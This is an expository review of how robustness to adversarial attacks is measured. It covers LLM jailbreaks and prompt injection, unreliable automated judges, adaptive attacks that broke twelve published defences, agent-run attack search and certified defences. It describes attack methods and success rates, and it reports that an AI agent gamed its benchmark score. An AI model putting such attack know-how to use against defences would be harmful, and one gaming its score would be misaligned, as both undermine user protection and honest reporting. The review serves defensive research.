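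A *jailbreak* is an input, usually written by the user, that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The basic logic of the arms-race standard applies to both, since one successful attack can refute a claim of robustness.

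### Attacks without a budget

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why the perturbation budget has no counterpart for language models. For images, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so the rules require the altered picture to stay close to the original. But a language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the user types. There is no original to stay close to, so researchers usually allow any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

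With every possible text allowed, the true robust accuracy of today's models may well be zero. Researchers can still compare how often attacks succeed within a given number of tries. For example, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance on each try, the success rate after *k* tries would be

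$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^k,$$

or 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. The real figures rise more slowly, which suggests that some of the attacker's goals are much harder to reach than others. A success rate means little unless it comes with the number of tries.

Some published comparisons of attacks have ignored differences in the number of attempts each attack gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method was in effect counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one got a single response per request. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%.

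Chouldechova and colleagues also sent an older model, Llama 2 7B, the same requests 50 times each without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, their judge rated at least one response harmful. In an earlier study of that model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%, though with a different judge. So some jailbreak methods may owe much of their apparent success to repetition, just as some transfer attacks on images owed theirs to extra copies of the picture.

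### Judging success in free text

A program can check whether an image classifier gave the wrong label, but whether a paragraph of text is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. The requests that researchers test with are also not always harmful. The study with 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests meant to break AI companies' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about politics against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. The study would have counted an answer to an allowed request as a success, even though the attacker hadn't defeated any defence.

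People are slow and expensive judges, so most researchers have another language model decide whether each response is harmful. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge flags a share *t* of the harmful responses and a share *u* of the harmless ones. The success rate that researchers measure is then, on average,

$$t\,\alpha + u\,(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks have a true success rate of 50% against each of two models. The judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, but its errors differ between the models. If it flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% of the second model's, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to flag its responses, whether harmful or harmless.

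The arms-race standard assumes that measured robust accuracy is never lower than true robust accuracy. A judge that flags harmless responses as harmful can violate this assumption, so a new attack can appear to defeat a defence that it has not weakened.

Automated judges can make large errors when counting successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with people's verdicts on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful, so it counted about 17% more successes than people did. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, and the one that caught the fewest would have reported only about 7% as many successes as people did.

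Attacks that try many times also trigger more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that produces 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this in an audit with 6,642 human-checked labels. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which can draw up to 10,000 responses per request, had the highest success rate of all the attacks before a simple correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest after it.

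The audit's title comes from its finding that judges did only slightly better than chance. This figure understates how well judges do in everyday use, because the audit covered only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. But whether an attack counts as a success depends on the flagged responses. Voting among several judges did not solve the problem, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

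Prompt injections are easier to score than jailbreaks. If the attacker wants an AI agent to send an email or delete a file, a program can check whether the agent did so. Results on prompt injection are therefore more trustworthy.

### Searching text, and models that change

Gradient attacks are harder to apply to text than to images, because an attacker can change a colour value slightly but can't move part of the way from one word to another. Rando and colleagues describe the gradient methods adapted to text as close to random search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best-known of these methods needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find a string of about 20 word fragments. Expert humans routinely did better by trial and error.

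Text attacks have therefore had no equivalent of PGD, so a defence that survives a gradient attack on text has passed a much weaker test than an image classifier that survives PGD.

Results are also hard to repeat. Researchers can still attack the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained in 2017, because its weights are public and fixed. Companies update commercial chatbots without saying so and surround them with filters, so someone who repeats an attack a month later may be testing a different system. The attacks can also be hard to obtain. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found reusable public code for only one adaptive attack on AI agents, because most researchers withhold their code for fear of misuse. That attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against a Gemini model, and the paper's own attack succeeded in 6.

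*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes returning to practices closer to those of image research, with shared leaderboards and a separate test for each type of harm. It criticises researchers for valuing record success rates against commercial models over reproducible results.

### Twelve defences and a contest

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed in October 2025 how little the existing tests had measured. They chose twelve published defences that covered a wide range of techniques:

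- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text that surrounds the user's request.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor add a separate detector.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The attacks came from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. For each defence, the team picked whichever they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team checked every attack by hand, because their automated attackers sometimes learned to score highly without achieving the real goal.

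The human attacks came from an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, which drew over 500 people. The contestants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Each of these had at least one successful contestant, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, since many people could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29, and the search did better than two of them.

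The table shows results on AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents carry out office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard attack, and the adaptive attack is the automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
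| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Defences that train the model to resist attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

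A few defences helped a little. PIGuard reduced the search's success against Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences offer no more robustness than having no defence. But in their own results, Spotlighting reduced the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which doesn't fit that claim very well. The difference is too large to be sampling error from 80 scenarios, though results also vary a lot between runs of the search.

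Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve language-model defences in one paper, which is a major advance by the arms-race standard. Yet they introduce their attacks with the words "Rather than proposing a fundamentally new attack", and say that existing ideas are enough when people apply them carefully. Tramèr and colleagues said much the same in 2020 about thirteen image defences. The jump in attack success rates from near zero to over 90% mostly shows how weak the original tests were, even after years of published warnings from image research.

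### Why reused prompts make a defence look strong

Many of the original tests used a fixed list of prompts from earlier papers. In the top row of the table, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with no defence at all, so even a useless defence would have scored perfectly on it. Researchers had collected the prompts because they worked on earlier models, and a newer model may resist them for reasons unrelated to the defence. Running the same prompts without the defence would reveal this, but only an adaptive attack can show whether the defence adds anything.

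Designers can also fit a defence to known attacks, deliberately or not. If they train a model on those attacks and test it on similar ones, a good score may only mean that the model recognises them. Researchers working on image models had already found that training on attacks prepared in advance gives little protection against new ones. Nasr and colleagues say that the defences that look almost unbeatable on public benchmarks often turn out to be some of the easiest to defeat.

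Adaptive attacks don't always make such a large difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% when the attacks were static and 41.8% when they were adaptive. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The defences may have been better than the twelve, or the attackers may have been weaker, but we can't tell which from the averages alone.

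### Automating the adaptive attack

Adaptive attacks might become routine if AI agents could design them. AutoAdvExBench had agents attack defended image classifiers. *Claudini* gave agents more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and a program to score new ones, and the agents tried to improve on the published methods. Their best method succeeded against MetaSecAlign on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier automated method, carefully tuned, succeeded on 82%. Against a model that OpenAI built to screen for unsafe content, the agents' attacks succeeded 80% of the time and the older methods less than 50%.

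The agents found few new ideas. Most of the gains came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting settings, and agents that started with only one of the methods did much worse. One agent ran out of legitimate improvements and began to game the score, for instance by searching for lucky random starting points. This improved its results in training but not on new test cases.

Nasr and colleagues had also already broken MetaSecAlign, reaching 96% in a different test. The agents' 100% is therefore evidence of a better search method, but it adds little to what was known about the defence. *Claudini* itself warns against comparing new attacks with untuned older ones.

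*Claudini* proposes that surviving this kind of automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence. This seems sensible, because it would have caught many of the weak evaluations and designers would no longer have to try hard to break their own work. But the agents needed full access to the model's gradients, so the test would not work on closed models unless the companies ran it themselves.

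### Is the field making any progress?

The position paper by Rando and colleagues, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". In the text, they warn more cautiously that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that this affects more than jailbreaks and prompt injections. For example, researchers trying to make a model forget dangerous knowledge once had to remove the influence of particular training examples, but now they want to remove whole topics, which have no clear boundaries.

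Rando and colleagues also answer four objections, one of which is that the work naturally looks harder because the field has moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when nobody can define it precisely. But they want researchers to state whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding. They think the scientific work should concentrate on small, well-defined problems, because researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope with larger ones.

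Another objection is that stopping jailbreaks might be easier than fixing image classifiers, because a model should never explain how to make explosives, whereas a classifier has to recognise guacamole in some pictures and not in others. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can give out the same knowledge in many forms, including in answers to questions that each look innocent. Some researchers hope to detect harmful intent inside the network instead, but attackers have defeated similar detectors for images.

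A more practical view is that companies can make attacks rare enough by adding several layers of protection. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they worry that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They say that keeping researchers out has led to serious security failures in the past.

The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but that models have barely improved against the worst ones, and that unreliable tests make progress hard to detect.

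Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published better evidence on this point in November 2026. They had teams of AI agents search for prompt injections in 100 scenarios, using four Gemini models as both attackers and targets. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash | Attacker: 3.7 Flash | Attacker: 3.8 Flash | Attacker: 4 Argon |
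|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Against the strongest attacker, resistance rose from 3% for the oldest target to 87% for the newest. Attackers improved too, but resistance still rose from 17% to 87% when each model attacked itself. These results are hard to reconcile with no progress. The test is also the kind of well-defined problem that Rando and colleagues recommend, because a program checked whether the target had carried out the planted instruction exactly.

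The same results support the warning about the worst case. Three attackers failed completely against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, and a company that had tested with only those three might have thought the problem solved. The fourth succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% with its full budget of 320 attempts. Injections collected from a large public contest had also given reassuring results, succeeding less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but those attacks were not adapted to the newer models.

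Google tested its own models with its own attacker, with protections outside the model switched off. It also planted harmless instructions, to separate a model's ability to ignore them from its knowledge of what is dangerous. So the results don't show how often a real attack on a Gemini product would succeed. The improvement also wasn't universal, since three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in only 1% of scenarios at the full budget, even though they do well on ordinary tests of ability.

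### Defences outside the model

Some designers no longer rely on the model to resist attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets against an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the model eventually leaked. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it. It probably succeeded largely because checking text for particular secrets is a much narrower task than recognising harmful content.

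Other designs limit what an AI agent can do. CaMeL draws up the agent's plan from the user's request before any untrusted text can influence it, and a separate program limits how the agent uses data. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their study because the study's attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. These designs come closer to a certificate than any of the twelve defences they tested, and the loss in performance can be modest. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. But CaMeL suits only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, and its designers found ways information could still leak.

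Narisetty and colleagues point out that most defences of this kind have faced only static tests, as the twelve defences had before October 2025. They independently tested Progent, which checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed against it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

An attacker who knows about a defence can always fall back on the static attack, so a good adaptive attack should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. The adaptive attack's lower success rate probably reflects a weak attack or random variation between runs. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template against a small model, and they describe the result as one small-scale data point.

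## Other ways to measure progress

Almost every robustness score so far depends on which attacks researchers tried, and a better attack can lower it. Some alternatives avoid that weakness, while others measure things the arms-race standard ignores, such as the resources an attack needs or what researchers learn from it.

### Certificates

A network's certified accuracy, V(f), is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and that have a certificate, a guarantee that no change within the perturbation budget alters the answer. It bounds true robust accuracy from below:

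$$V(f) \;\le\; R(f) \;\le\; U_A(f).$$

Some researchers hoped early on that tools for verifying networks would end the arms race and give defenders a lasting advantage. Testing gives engineers a lower bound on how many inputs fail, but for security they need an upper bound.

A verifier can look for a certificate by turning the network and the budget into a system of constraints, then checking whether any allowed picture gets a different label. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that doing this exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the network's size. Many researchers therefore build networks that are easier to certify.

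One method limits how fast the network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance *d* moves the scores by at most L*d*. Under ℓ2, the lead of the top score over the runner-up can then shrink by at most √2·L per unit of distance, so the answer cannot change within a radius of

$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where F holds the scores and *y* is the top label. A large lead proves nothing if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose top label led by 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but lost that lead within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, for which a lead of only 0.34 is enough.

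*Randomised smoothing* works with any network. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. If the top two labels get shares p_A and p_B of the vote, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.32. An attacker could change one colour value by 81 levels, or all 3,072 by about 1.5 levels each, without changing the result of the vote.

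The formula works because noise blurs the differences between nearby pictures. For any underlying network, moving the picture a distance *d* changes each Φ⁻¹ term by at most *d*/σ. The difference between the two terms therefore shrinks by at most 2*d*/σ, so it stays positive as long as *d* is less than R.

The defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each answer requires many runs of the network. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 99.993%. At σ = 0.25, that limits the radius to about 0.95, but covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. More noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calls the radii that smoothing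 can certify under ℓ∞ "inherently small".

### The certified gap on CIFAR-10

At that budget of 8 levels, the best certified accuracy in a comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) is 40.39%. The RobustBench leader has the best measured accuracy, 73.71%. These figures are about 33 points apart, but they come from different networks, and the gap between certified and measured accuracy can be much smaller within one network.

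| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT, its student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not reported | 40.39% |

Melis and colleagues introduced AD-CERT, a training method in which the student learns to respond to attacked pictures as its teacher responds to the unaltered ones. The student also learns to do well on a conservative check called *interval bound propagation*. This check starts with the lowest and highest values that each colour could take within the budget, then works out the same range for each unit in the next layer, and so on to the logits. If the correct label's lowest possible logit is above every other label's highest, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so a robust network can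 fail the check unless its training has kept them narrow.

The student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. No attack within the budget can lower its score by more than 0.85 points, so the arms race is practically over for this network. The teacher's true robust accuracy may be close to 42%, but nobody can prove it, because a verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each.

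This certainty reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. According to *VanillaBench*, networks trained to resist this budget are on average about 12 points less accurate than the best undefended one. SortNet is about 45 points less accurate. Progress at this budget has also been slow. Five earlier methods for ordinary network designs all have certified accuracies between 35.25% and 35.52%, barely below AD-CERT's. Certified accuracy has improved more with a budget of only 2 levels, from 55.99% for plain interval training to 65.08% for AD-CERT.

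Certificates have improved more under small ℓ2 budgets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255, compared with 61.4% for a 2021 method. A larger network also trained on synthetic images reached 81.7%. This distance is so small that an attacker who changes every colour value equally can move each by less than one level. But Hu and colleagues also certified networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, where they raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%. A valid certified score, unlike one measured by running attacks, stays correct when somebody finds a better attack.

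Certificates can still be misleading, because they guarantee that a network's answer is stable under small perturbations but not that it is correct. A network that confidently misclassifies an image can therefore have a valid certificate for the wrong answer. Certificates also don't cover attacks that exceed the perturbation budget.

The software that issues robustness certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in one certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits as robust, although attackers could find adversarial examples within the certified distance. Errors can also come from a common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant L, which approaches the true value from below. If a program stops early and puts L at 0.8 when it is really 1, every certified radius comes out 25% too large.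 Attacks are a good check on such errors, because one adversarial example inside a certified radius proves the certificate false.

### Planted weak points

Robust accuracy is an average over a test set, so it doesn't show how easily the weakest inputs fail. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) tried to expose these worst cases by planting them, an idea they took from audits of privacy protections.

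They first look for training pictures that probably lie close to a boundary between two labels. If m(x) is the correct label's lead over the runner-up, the score is

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1 .$$

The second term estimates how much of the lead an attacker could remove within the budget. The auditors give the lowest-scoring pictures the runner-up's label and train the defended network on the altered dataset. Then they check whether a small change to each of these "canaries" makes the network predict the picture's original label.

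When canaries made up 1% of the training data, this method succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had learned. An ordinary attack with the same budget of 8 levels succeeded on only 36.82% of normal pictures. Jung and Szyller take the difference as evidence of failures that standard tests miss.

That claim seems too strong. An ordinary attack pushes a network away from the right answer, while the canary attack pushes it back towards the right answer on a picture that the auditors deliberately mislabelled. The network memorised the wrong label as an exception to nearly everything else it learned, so it isn't surprising that a small change can undo this. The audit may be useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't lower the bound on any correctly labelled picture. It also requires retraining the network, so outsiders can't run it on a finished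 model.

### The cost of an attack

People call a defence "broken" whether it took an afternoon to defeat or a year. Reporting the cost of reaching some success rate would separate these cases. The cost might be in expert hours, money, computing or queries. If K(f) is the lowest possible cost of defeating a network f, and researchers have tried a set A of attacks that reach the chosen success rate, they observe

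$$K_A(f) = \min_{a \in A} \operatorname{cost}(a, f) \;\ge\; K(f).$$

This has the same one-sided error as measured robust accuracy, since a cheaper attack may exist.

Even when a defence can still be broken, progress can be measured by how much computation or how many queries an attack needs. In Go, nine rounds of training did not make KataGo unbeatable, but they greatly increased the computation needed to exploit it when it searched deeply. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) counted queries. Their attackers see only the labels a network assigns. An attacker starts with a picture that already has the target label and moves it towards the picture it is meant to resemble, querying the network along the way to check that the label hasn't changed. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance remaining between the two pictures for an attack called HSJA.

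| CIFAR-10 network | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.42 | 1.43 | 0.41 |
| Adversarially trained | 3.73 | 1.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers call the effect of adversarial training "a tax on the attacker". The attack succeeded every time on both networks, because any distance below 3 counted as a success. But after 5,000 queries, the changes needed to fool the adversarially trained network were still almost twice as large as those needed for the other.

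The same experiments show how badly a weak attack can inflate the estimated difficulty of fooling a network. With its published settings, another attack, BAGS, was still at a distance of 7.26 after 5,000 queries to the undefended network and succeeded 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning tuned its settings, it reached 1.26 with only 1,000 queries and succeeded 100% of the time.

It also matters whether the cost is for the first attack or for later ones. If developing an attack costs $50,000 and each use costs $1, a thousand uses cost $51 each on average, but anyone who obtains the finished attack pays only $1 per use. Cost estimates go out of date quickly, especially now that AI agents can attempt an attack for a few dollars.

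Raising the cost of an attack gives useful protection only if the new cost is more than attackers can gain or afford. A few extra seconds of computing would stop few attackers, but an increase from ten dollars to a million might stop most criminals.

### Unfamiliar attacks and quick repairs

A defence's score also depends on whether its designers have seen the attack. Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the order of moves matters a great deal. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. His example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. The website is the attacker here, because it is trying to fool a neural network, and it has to commit to its puzzles first. Programs have been able to read them since 2013. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the defence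 and adapt, which Goodfellow calls the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

Testing a defence on *held-out attacks*, kinds of attack absent from its training, comes closer to the harder game. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that greatly improved a network's resistance to StAdv, even though the network had trained only on ℓ2 attacks.

Researchers can instead assume that some new attacks will succeed and measure the *speed of repair*, meaning how well the defence works after its designers have seen them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues provide results of both kinds for a defence that monitors incoming queries and uses a trained network to measure how similar they are. If a new query is too similar to the last one it flagged as suspicious, the defence returns the second most likely label instead of the first, which misleads an attacker searching for the decision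 boundary. Reinforcement learning adjusts the similarity threshold. The defence barely affects ordinary users, whose queries still get the right label more than 91% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The researchers compared it with Blacklight, an earlier defence that also looks for similar queries. They tested both against OARS, which modifies existing attacks to evade such defences. The table shows how often the OARS version of HSJA succeeded.

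| Defence | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 50% | 72% |
| New defence, not trained on OARS | 50% | 65% |
| New defence, retrained on OARS | 5% | 7% |

On the held-out test, the new defence was little or no better than Blacklight. But it was easy to repair, and retraining cut the attack's success rate by about 90%. The researchers did not report how few examples the retraining needed, or whether a new attack would have defeated the repaired version.

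Held-out tests lose their value with use, because designers who know which attacks are in the test can pick the ideas that happen to do well on it, just as they can with AutoAttack. Repair is limited because it starts only after somebody notices the attack. If new attacks appear once a month and each takes three days to notice and fix, the system is exposed about 10% of the time. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but if a system leaks someone's password, fixing it later doesn't help them.

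### Training attacker and defender together

The arms race between papers is slow, and attacks and defences are usually tested against opponents that were not designed to counter them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attacks and defences against each other in one experiment. The table shows attack success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 test cases, each with up to 5,000 queries.

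| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Trained | None | 100% | 100% |
| Published settings | Fixed settings | 0% | 7% |
| Trained | Fixed settings | 93% | 85% |
| Published settings | Trained | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained | Frozen after training | 30% | 2% |
| Frozen after retraining | Retrained | 0% | 0% |
| Learning (best result for attack) | Learning | 5% | 23% |
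| Learning (best result for defence) | Learning | 0% | 1% |

The success rate rises and falls as each side responds to the other's last move. But the attackers' peaks get lower, with BAGS falling from 100% to 93% and then 30%, which looks more like progress by the defence than an endless cycle. The peaks fell even though, from the sixth row onwards, the attackers could also transform their queries to make them look less alike.

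Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that the rates level off near an equilibrium, where the defence holds attackers to between 1% and 36% even in its worst case. This is more informative than one defence's score against one fixed attack. However, two players who learn at the same time are not guaranteed to settle at an equilibrium, and the experiments covered only two datasets and attacks with a chosen target label. In tests with more than 5,000 queries, the trained attackers kept getting closer to the original picture, so an attacker who makes more queries might do better than these figures suggest.

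The main limitation is that reinforcement learning could adjust only three or four settings of each attack and the transformations that hid its queries. It could not produce a new kind of attack, so the equilibrium applies only to the moves that were available. The defence also works only against attackers who query the system, so someone who prepares adversarial examples on another network could bypass it. AI agents that write their own attack code could make such experiments much less restricted.

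### What an attack explains

Attacks can also be valuable for what they teach about a network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* brought the accuracy of several defences close to zero, but its explanation of why they had seemed robust was probably more useful, because other researchers could apply it to new defences. The minus-sign attack on SABRE also brought that defence's accuracy close to zero, but it explained only one bug.

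Casper and colleagues designed attacks to help explain what a classifier responds to. Changes to individual pixels usually look like noise, so a person learns little from them. Their method instead alters the internal state of an image generator until it produces a visible feature, such as a small patch, that fools the classifier on many pictures. A person then looks at the patch, guesses what the classifier is responding to and tests the guess with an ordinary object.

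One patch that made a network classify bees as flies contained brightly coloured balls. The researchers guessed that other coloured circles would work too, and pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. In another case, adding a blue object to a picture of an Indian elephant made the network classify it as an African elephant.

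These tests provide evidence for an explanation because the prediction could have failed. But the evidence is selective, since the researchers tried up to ten natural objects in most cases and showed the six pictures out of 50 in which the trick worked best. They also tried an existing method that generates pictures of what a network associates with each label. It gave little sign of the link between traffic lights and flies, and none of the link between blue objects and African elephants, so the new attacks probably revealed something the older method missed.

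Casper and colleagues compare their method with about 30 earlier attacks and related methods by listing which of seven abilities each one has. The abilities include working on any picture, working in the physical world and suggesting natural objects that will fool the network, but not defeating a defended network. Only their method has all seven, though they chose the list themselves and note that two methods with the same ability may not be equally good at it. To test the physical attacks, they printed ten patches and photographed each next to nine objects. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was 31%, but it varied widely.

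Casper and colleagues tested how much adversarial training helps against their attacks. They trained networks to choose between two similar labels, such as lion and tiger, using a mixture of normal and attacked pictures. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average. Under the arms-race standard, this result would count against the attack, since a well-known defence can largely stop it. Casper and colleagues saw it as a promising sign that training a network on its mistakes can help correct them. Both interpretations are uncertain because they did not design new attacks against the retrained networks.

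Explanatory value is hard to score, and a person still has to interpret each patch. Casper and colleagues were working on a benchmark that would plant known flaws in networks and measure whether a tool helps people find them.
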